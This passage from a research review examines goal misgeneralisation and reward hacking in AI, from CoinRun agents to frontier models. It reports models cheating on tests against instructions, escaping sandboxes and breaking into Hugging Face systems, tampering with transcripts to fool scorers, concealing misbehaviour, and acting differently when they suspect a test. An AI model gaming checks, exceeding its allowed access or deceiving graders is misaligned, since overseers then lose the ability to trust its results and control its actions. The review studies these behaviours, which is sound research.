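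This ability might help a planner that is already thinking through a dangerous plan, where Turner's argument gives it no protection. But a persuasive plan reaches the evaluator through the planner's ordinary thinking, so it may not cause anything as unusual as an injected concept. These experiments also did not test whether a model can notice that its judgement of a plan has become corrupted.

### Foreseeing the effect of a change

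Language models have shown only limited ability to foresee how a change would affect them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour to improve their self-predictions. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so to some extent they had learned to describe their earlier behaviour. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

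Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic trained models to predict the effects of fine-tuning. A model saw examples from a dataset, such as bad career advice, and had to answer a question about another topic, such as investing, as it would after being fine-tuned on those examples. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to see how it actually answered. They used 50 topics to train this ability and 50 others to test it.

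After this practice, a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) predicted more accurately how harmful its later answers would be. It also did better than estimates that ignored either the dataset or the topic of the question, but a model with 0.5 billion parameters didn't. The larger model's success may not be very impressive, because a person who had seen a few examples could guess that bad advice on one topic leads to bad advice on others.

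The same researchers looked for effects that would be harder to guess. In one case, they fine-tuned a model on data that included questions such as "Which place is related to the number 91?", with the answer "Danzig". The model then named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an overly aggressive one. The trained predictor's answers were Belgium and Montenegro. The researchers couldn't reproduce any truly surprising effects in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they couldn't test whether their method would predict such effects.

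In a small study, Cocola (2025) found that fine-tuning made a model more likely to choose "alternative conspiracy media" in multiple-choice tests, although its training data never mentioned conspiracy theories. A planner that judged changes by its current values could still accept this kind of fine-tuning, because it wouldn't foresee the effect.

General knowledge about training can also mislead a model. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5 predicted how far the error of other models would fall during the rest of their training. For one group of runs that went through the same data several times, it typically predicted 2.7 times the actual fall when it knew about the repetition, compared with 0.7 times when it saw only the error so far. Its explanations usually mentioned memorization or overfitting, which are real effects of repeating data, but it greatly overestimated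 them. A forecaster that learns from completed training runs might do better. *SimHack* (2026) uses a few such runs to build a simulator that predicts when a new training setup will lead to widespread reward hacking. But the simulator is a separate program, so its forecasts wouldn't be self-predictions.

The agents in *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) predict the result of a proposed change to their own program before testing it, and use the prediction to revise the change. Across four domains, they improved more than other agents with the same budget, and their predictions became more accurate with experience. However, they predict only their task performance, so the results don't show whether an agent would reject a change that made it more capable but altered its values.

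*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) let some agents revise their values as they worked. Each agent began with a written statement of a value, such as openness or conservation. Revision made the agents' scores on programming problems more alike. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores was three times as large among agents with fixed values. On an early reading, the revised statements had become longer and more specific to the task. However, these values were instructions for how to work, and the researchers judged the agents by their programming scores. The agents also didn't have to predict what their revised values would lead them to do, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept the original values if they had known the effects of changing them.

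## Training experiments on misgeneralised goals and reward hacking

The experiments on self-prediction do not show how an agent comes to hold a wrong proxy, or whether it would act differently if it knew about the proxy. Researchers have studied both questions by controlling the rewards used to train agents and language models, then checking where behaviour departs from the intended task.

### The agent that ran past the coin

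In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so it had to learn general skills.

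The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a later repeat, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent picked up the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels. A baseline agent picked it up in 55.5 per cent, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

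The reward was correct, but moving right earned as much reward in training as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them wherever they were placed.

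Langosco and colleagues found other proxies too. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, even those it had no use for, before opening the last chests. A diamond planner that had always been short of graphite might similarly hoard graphite.

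### Why the wall is an endorsed substitute

The CoinRun agent had an actor-critic design. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates of future reward for 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

So the agent's own evaluator, the critic, scored reaching the wall as a success. Nothing had misled the agent about where the coin was, and the agent had not tampered with the critic to get a better score later. This makes the wall an endorsed substitute, like the shed full of moissanite. Pointing out the coin would not have helped, because the critic gave the coin no weight.

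The actor's proxy differed from the critic's. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through in all 114 cases. In the debate about liemonds, the defender had argued that an actor need not aim for high scores from its critic. This actor didn't aim for them, but it didn't learn to seek the coin either.

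The agent's network also chose each move directly from the screen, without planning. The experiment therefore shows how training can produce a wrong value, but not what a planner would do with one. A planner that searched for the outcome this critic rated highest would presumably stop at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues also calculated how likely paths on a small grid were to be goal-directed rather than aimless. The probability was 99.99 per cent for a path that led reliably to the goal's old location and 7 per cent for one that mostly wandered. But the calculation uses only behaviour, so it can't show that the agent represents a goal, let alone that it knows which goal it has.

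### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training can leave a wrong goal in place. If the coin is away from the wall in only one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs to the wall loses at most 0.1 per cent of its average reward, so training does little to correct it. The proposed remedy trains the agent to minimise its largest shortfall from the best achievable reward in any level. An agent that ignores the coin has a large shortfall in the unusual level, so that level now has a strong effect on training. The paper reports promising results, though the method still has to find such levels.

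Better labels would not settle which policy a model learns either. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a model trained on labels that are always correct might learn to predict the correct label or to predict what the human engineer would say. These two policies give the same answers in training but different answers later, for example on code written to fool the engineer. Turner's two children differed in the same way, though they behaved alike on an ordinary school day.

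*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a study of whether one can predict an agent's goal from its training history. It covers more than 100 training pipelines and tests each resulting agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. A reflective planner trying to predict what it would pursue in a new situation would face the same problem.

In language models, the outcome also depends on what a model already associates with the behaviour it is learning. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 19,000 invented documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. They then trained the model on coding tasks until it learned to cheat on the tests. It became much more likely to give reasons based on consequences when answering ethical questions, even though the coding reward had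 nothing to do with ethics. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone.

### When cheating on tests spreads

The CoinRun agent scored poorly on the reward it was trained on, whereas a reward hacker scores well on it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, examines what else changes in a model that learns to reward hack. The researchers told models about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in extra training documents or in hints in the prompt. The models then practised coding tasks from Anthropic's training environments, in which the cheats worked.

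The models learned to cheat, and they also behaved worse in tests that had little to do with coding. They pretended to share their trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, although training had not rewarded any of this. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when one narrow bad habit leads to broader bad behaviour.

Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, giving the models more varied safety training, and telling them during training that cheating was acceptable. With the last of these, called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated, but the other misconduct mostly did not appear. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompting reduced this other misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent.

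Jose and Stastny suggest that permission to cheat helps because models learn from their pretraining text to associate reward hacking with bad character. A model that cheats against its instructions would then be practising acting as a bad character, while one that cheats with permission would be doing what it was told.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers a rough mathematical account of how such prompts suppress a trait. Let $\Delta T_s$ be the change that training produces in an unwanted trait when the prompt contains the instruction $s$, and let $\Delta T$ be the change without it. Then

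$$\Delta T \approx k\,\Delta T_s$$

where $k$ measures how far the effect of training carries over, and is often between 0 and 1. If the instruction already makes the model show the trait 90 per cent of the time, training can add only 10 points. With $k$ at 0.5, an invented figure, about 5 of these remain once the instruction is gone. This describes the trait that the instruction asks for. It does not by itself explain why permission to cheat prevents sabotage.

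Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that a model had to cheat to pass. They combined ten measures of misconduct into one score. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. Models given permission to cheat in the prompt also cheated, but their misconduct scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat.

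Jose and Stastny then tried to give a model the permission in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association between reward hacking and misconduct instead of breaking it. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and more extensive training on such documents might work.

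Learning to cheat also leads to wider misconduct less reliably than the Anthropic study might suggest. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit from permitting cheating. A separate team trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a wider range of coding tasks without telling them about any cheats. Both learned to cheat and did so on some unfamiliar tasks, but they showed almost no other misconduct. Forbidding cheating in the strongest terms reduced it only temporarily and led to no wider misconduct. The team suggested that varied tasks may have taught the models a collection of tricks instead of a character. A researcher who commented on the results knew of several earlier unpublished failures to produce the effect, so the published record probably makes it look more common than it is.

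In all these experiments, the exploited proxy was a test program outside the model, so cheating on it required no self-deception. But in the experiments where misconduct spread, exploiting this outside proxy changed the model's dispositions. A reflective planner that could foresee this change would have a reason not to cheat even if it did not care about the test, just as Turner's value-child walks away from a conversation that would distract him later. It could not predict the change just by asking itself what it thinks of cheating, since Jose and Stastny's model would have given a reassuring answer to that question.

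### Whether understanding comes before hacking

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* tracks how a model's understanding of a flawed test develops during training. Its main experiments use Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a coding model. The model was rewarded for the share of tests its solutions passed in an incomplete test program with three known flaws. A complete test program, not used in training, measured whether the solutions worked. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 80 per cent on the incomplete program and less than 10 per cent on the complete one.

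At intervals, the researchers showed the model a solution and asked whether it solved the task, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how a wrong solution could pass those tests. Two other AI models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers also looked for signs of the same three abilities in the model's written reasoning and internal activity.

| Ability | First clear in internal activity | First clear in answers |
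|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | step 22 | step 27 |
| Predicting what the flawed tests accept | step 43 | step 47 |
| Explaining how a wrong solution can pass | step 96 | step 103 |

Sustained hacking, with hacks making up at least a quarter of the model's solutions, began at about step 164. The model's understanding of the flaws also helped predict how often it would hack later. After checkpoints where fewer than 5 per cent of solutions were hacks but the model understood the flaws well, it was hacking 37 per cent of the time 20 steps later. The rate was 25 per cent after checkpoints where the model already hacked more often but understood the flaws less.

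The model understood what it was doing before it began hacking frequently, but not when it first hacked. By its own account, it exploited flaws by mistake at first and knowingly later. In one example from step 40, it exploited a flaw and thought its solution was correct. By step 80 it wasn't sure. At step 140 it acknowledged that it wasn't solving the problem, noted that the tests would accept the answer, and submitted it. Across a fixed set of hacks, the share that the model defended as correct fell from 82 per cent at step 40 to 14 per cent at step 200, while the share it recognised as wrong rose from 11 to 74 per cent.

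The researchers then changed the reward partway through. When they fixed two of the three flaws, the model switched to exploiting the third, and its answers about that flaw improved 12 to 17 steps before its hacking shifted. When they based the reward on the complete tests, hacks fell from 40 to 3 per cent of the model's solutions, but its understanding hardly changed. After they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

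Knowing about the gap did not stop the model from exploiting it. The reward largely determined whether the model hacked, and its knowledge seems to have made hacking quicker to learn and easier to redirect. The knowledge also had some causal effect on hacking. When the researchers removed the internal patterns linked to the three abilities, hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61 to 59 per cent. But the intervention also made the model fail more often in ordinary ways.

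These measurements are limited because asking the model how a wrong solution could pass may prompt an idea it wouldn't have had while coding. About a third of the flaws that the model could explain when asked were missing from its written reasoning, which gives this concern some support, but the model may also have considered some of them without writing them down.

The proxy was again outside the model, so the results don't show that a planner would exploit its own evaluator. But they fit Foster's point that knowing about an error deters an agent only if it wants something the false score doesn't provide. This training gave the model no reason to care about the complete tests until the researchers rewarded it for passing them.

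### Models that grade their own work

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), the same language model rewrote and judged college application essays, starting from 23 written by people. In each of five rounds, one copy of the model scored the essay and gave advice, and another copy rewrote it. People with humanities backgrounds scored every version using the same rubric.

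When GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The two sets of scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge inflated its scores less, and the human scores rose in later rounds. No training took place between rounds, so the drift came entirely from the exchange between author and judge.

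The judge's scores drifted away from the human ones when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the discussion, gave scores close to the human ones.

This is closer to exploiting one's own judgement, because the same network wrote and scored the essays. But the network did not need to intend it. Pan and colleagues suggest that both roles misread the rubric in the same ways and drifted towards essays that fit those misreadings. The fresh copy's accuracy also suggests that a reflective planner could, as a precaution, have its plans judged without the reasoning behind them. This would catch errors that arise during planning, but not those already built into the evaluator.

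Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, made the model's grade its actual reward. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. If a model can always award itself 1, and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$, then one honest step costs a reward-maximizing agent at least

$$Q(s, a_w) - Q(s, a) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

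where $a_w$ is the action of awarding full marks and $a$ is any honest action. The agent can go back to full marks afterwards, so the loss is confined to that one step, but it is always positive. The result resembles the theorem about hedonistic agents, and like that theorem it assumes an agent that maximizes the score.

The experiments used two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared three kinds of training. In the first, an outside measure set the reward. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. On a news summarisation task, Llama's reward in the third case rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with 0.20 when the outside measure set the reward. Its grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't.

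The 0.55 needs careful interpretation because the outside measure counts words shared with a reference summary, so even a good summary may score far below 1. The comparison between the two conditions is more informative than either figure alone, and it suggests that control over the reward caused much of the inflation. On arithmetic, where answers are clearly right or wrong, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75 per cent right.

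The model produced the grade, but that doesn't make the grade part of the model's values. Training may have taught the model to write a high number regardless of how it judged its summary, or it may have made that judgement more lenient. The experiment doesn't distinguish these two possibilities, and only the second would resemble a planner corrupting its own evaluator. The model didn't predict the change and choose it in either case.

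A related failure appears in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where a model learned to solve problems by satisfying an evaluator that answered questions about its solutions. When the model evaluated itself, accuracy improved at first. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. In this setting, a small amount of outside evidence, in the form of correct answers for just 1 per cent of the problems, was enough to prevent the collapse when given to the evaluator.

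### When a model's answers vote on the truth

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes another way to train without outside labels. The model answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. This should help as long as the majority is right more often than a single answer. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 15 independent answers will be right about 79 per cent of the time. But if the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 21 per cent of the time, and training will mostly reward the wrong answer.

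*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a proof that this kind of reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. A model can therefore become certain of an error just because the error was its most likely answer before training. This does involve the model's own judgement, but the model would have no reason to treat the answer as a mistake unless it had some other way to check it.

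The reward can also lead a model to give an answer that contradicts its own working. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave 0 as its final answer to a chemistry problem and a physics problem, although its working contained the right answer each time. All its attempts ended in 0, so they agreed and earned full reward. The proxy here was agreement, a rule the researchers had imposed from outside. The model wasn't fooling itself about the chemistry, because it had solved the problem before reporting 0.

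Scattered errors are much less harmful than consistent ones. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that randomly reversing up to 30 per cent of correct labels left the direction of training unchanged, because the errors cancelled out. Training with rewards that favoured one kind of response everywhere, such as confident answers, gave measurably worse results. The paper concludes that a model's own labels can replace outside checking if the remaining errors are few and confined to particular questions, but should fail where many questions share the same misconception. A diamond planner that trained itself on its own scores could therefore recover from misjudging a few stones, but if it took every moissanite crystal for a diamond, training would make it more certain of that mistake.

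## Reward hacking observed in frontier models

The models in the last section cheated in experiments designed to study cheating. Evaluators have also caught frontier models cheating on tests meant only to measure their capabilities. These cases show less about how the cheating arose, but the models are far more capable than the earlier ones, and many write out their reasoning as they work.

### Cheating against instructions

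In June 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported that recent models were reward hacking on its tasks. It also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives the results:

| Instruction | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
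| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The table doesn't give the number of attempts, so the differences may be due to chance. But a model that cheated only because it misunderstood the request should have stopped when METR asked it to use the intended methods, and these instructions made little difference.

Rogero also describes cases from 2026. In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Anthropic found that the same model tried to recover the answer key in 18 runs of a web-search test and succeeded in two. The research group Transluce studied real coding sessions and found that models often misled ordinary users by exaggerating their success or weakening the checks on their work.

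### Three time horizons for one model

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended on how METR treated cheating. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

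Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if METR counted these attempts as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of what Sol can do.

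The largest figure is at least 23 times the smallest. This gap is a large evaluation error by METR's standard, because the tests gave Sol credit for work that METR doesn't think it did. We can't tell from the figures whether Sol would have considered the extra credit an error.

METR also noted that Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was obvious and that OpenAI had reported it, since this suggested OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. But it warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

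### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness. Some of the agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 of these had joined the attack.

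Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. In its technical report, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This suggests that the agents cheated mainly after failing to solve a task honestly.

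Within hours, the agents could produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had found in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. They had AI agents identify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

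| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and their AI agents had made mistakes elsewhere in the investigation.

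OpenAI gives a different motive, saying the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts overlap. In both, the agents wanted to pass the test, and records of other attempts could contain solutions as well as clues about the scorer. The independent account seems more convincing for the agents that already thought their tasks were impossible, since they had little reason to expect a legitimate solution to exist.

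The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had found their answers, and they put a great deal of work into passing that check. Turner gives a similar example of an agent that tries to please an imaginary Einstein. This behaviour is hard to explain as a habit of repeating tricks that had worked before. The agents had formed a picture of the scorer and planned around it, as a grader-optimiser would.

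However, a grader-optimiser that cared only about its own score would not have helped other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Many had little to lose, because they were almost out of time or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But agents also shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores. OpenAI had trained its models to work together using an official tool, and it believes this training led to the unauthorised cooperation.

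### Whether the agents knew they were cheating

Wijk and colleagues had between 10 and 30 transcripts checked for signs that the agents knew their behaviour was unintended, and found that the agents often said so. They found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. This makes it hard to believe that the models might not have considered their work cheating, as Fortune (2026) suggested in July. One agent wrote that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but carried on because its task was impossible and others were doing the same. Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, but such refusals were rare.

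Both investigations found that the agents tried to deceive automated graders but showed little sign of trying to deceive people. This also suggests that the agents were trying to get a passing grade, although the searches could have missed subtler attempts.

OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. This kind of cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. As in the controlled experiments with flawed coding tests, the models knew about the gap between the test and the task, but training had rewarded them for exploiting it.

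Instructions could still make a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could become over 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when run with the system prompt and surrounding software of its public products. Those prompts tell a model to stay within bounds. The models' wish to pass therefore did not override everything else.

### Lower rates in the newest models

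In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the same model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. A model could solve most of them only by escaping the environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

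In most of these scenarios, a model had to accept failure to stay within its limits. The lower rate could mean that Mythos 5.2 prioritizes its limits over passing. But Help Net Security also reports that the new models suspected they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being benchmarked can make it cheat less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also made false claims about the numbers in its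 own code, so some of its cheating at first looked like a grading mistake. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside the model. In its safety audits, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores how much the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness was linked to a specific choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

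Rates of cheating also vary greatly between models and between tests. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, has a test called CheatBench, on which the rates in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* run from 11 to 78 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in four of these tests:

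| Test | Opus 5.5's rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's weakened environment | 3.3% |
| Gray Swan's reward hacking test | 4.1% |
| CheatBench | 11% |
| The benchmark that peralice used | about 30% |

The tests differ in what they count as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example from Gray Swan's test, in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. The agent might have been careless rather than deliberately exploiting a proxy. A low cheating rate on one test is therefore weak evidence about a model's motives.

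### Somebody else's scorer

The transcripts support the view that some models knowingly exploit a proxy. But as in the training experiments, the proxy was a scorer outside the model, which a model can exploit without deceiving itself.

One agent in the Hugging Face incident came close to drawing this distinction when it noted that it could edit its transcript but that doing so would not change its own memory. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tampered with their transcripts to mislead the scorer, and the agents had no reason to mislead themselves.

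None of the cases above is a clear case of self-deception. To show one, researchers would first need evidence of what a model values, such as work it does carefully when nobody is scoring it. They would then need to find the model choosing a plan because it predicts that it will later rate the result highly, even though it also predicts that the plan will fail by those values.

### Whether the stated reasons were the real ones

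A model's written reasoning may not cause its actions. But METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always revealed that the model was using the clue. The attack on Hugging Face took many steps, so the agents probably needed their reasoning to plan it, and their stated interest in the scorer is likely genuine.

Their remarks about ethics and scope are less certain evidence. An agent could have carried out the same plan without writing that the plan was out of scope, so the remark may not have influenced its actions. A model's reasoning may also lead it to conclude that it is doing nothing wrong. In another benchmark that Rogero describes, 72 per cent of reward hacking episodes included an explicit justification, and the models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

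OpenAI could test whether the agents' false belief about the scorer explains their behaviour by repeating the evaluation in a secure environment and convincing some agents that the scorer checks only the final answer. If their stated reasons were the real ones, agents that already had the answer would submit it and stop trying to alter their transcripts. Researchers could also delete an agent's remark that a plan is out of scope and let the agent continue from there. If this never changed what the agent did, the remark probably had no effect on its decision.

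### Models that value passing the test

Training may have taught these models to value passing tests. A pass would then be an endorsed substitute, like the planner's moissanite, and a model that cheated to get one would not be deceiving itself. Rogero describes an experiment that supports this reading. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what its users, its developers and the grader preferred. When human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its training progressed.

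But a model that valued only passing should not have responded so strongly to OpenAI's product prompts, unless they led it to expect that cheating would fail. It seems more likely that these models value passing and also give some weight to their instructions. The agent that knew the attack was out of scope may therefore have been acting against one of its own values. But it openly stated the conflict and chose passing anyway, so it was trading one value against another without deceiving itself.

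Researchers could test this by letting a model choose, before it starts work, between a sound scorer and one with a flaw it knows how to exploit. They would then give it the flawed scorer whatever it chose.

| Scorer it chooses | What it does with the flawed scorer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Cheats | It values the pass |
| Sound | Works honestly | It values the work |
| Sound | Cheats | It acts against a preference it had beforehand |

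The model in the last row would be the most interesting. If it chose the sound scorer because it predicted that it would otherwise cheat, it would be acting like Turner's value-child.

However, a model might also choose the sound scorer because it suspects that the researchers are judging its choice. The researchers could penalize that choice, for example by giving the model less time, but a model that wanted to look honest might accept the penalty. They would need to convince the model that its choice was not part of a test, which may be difficult with a model like Fable 5.2.
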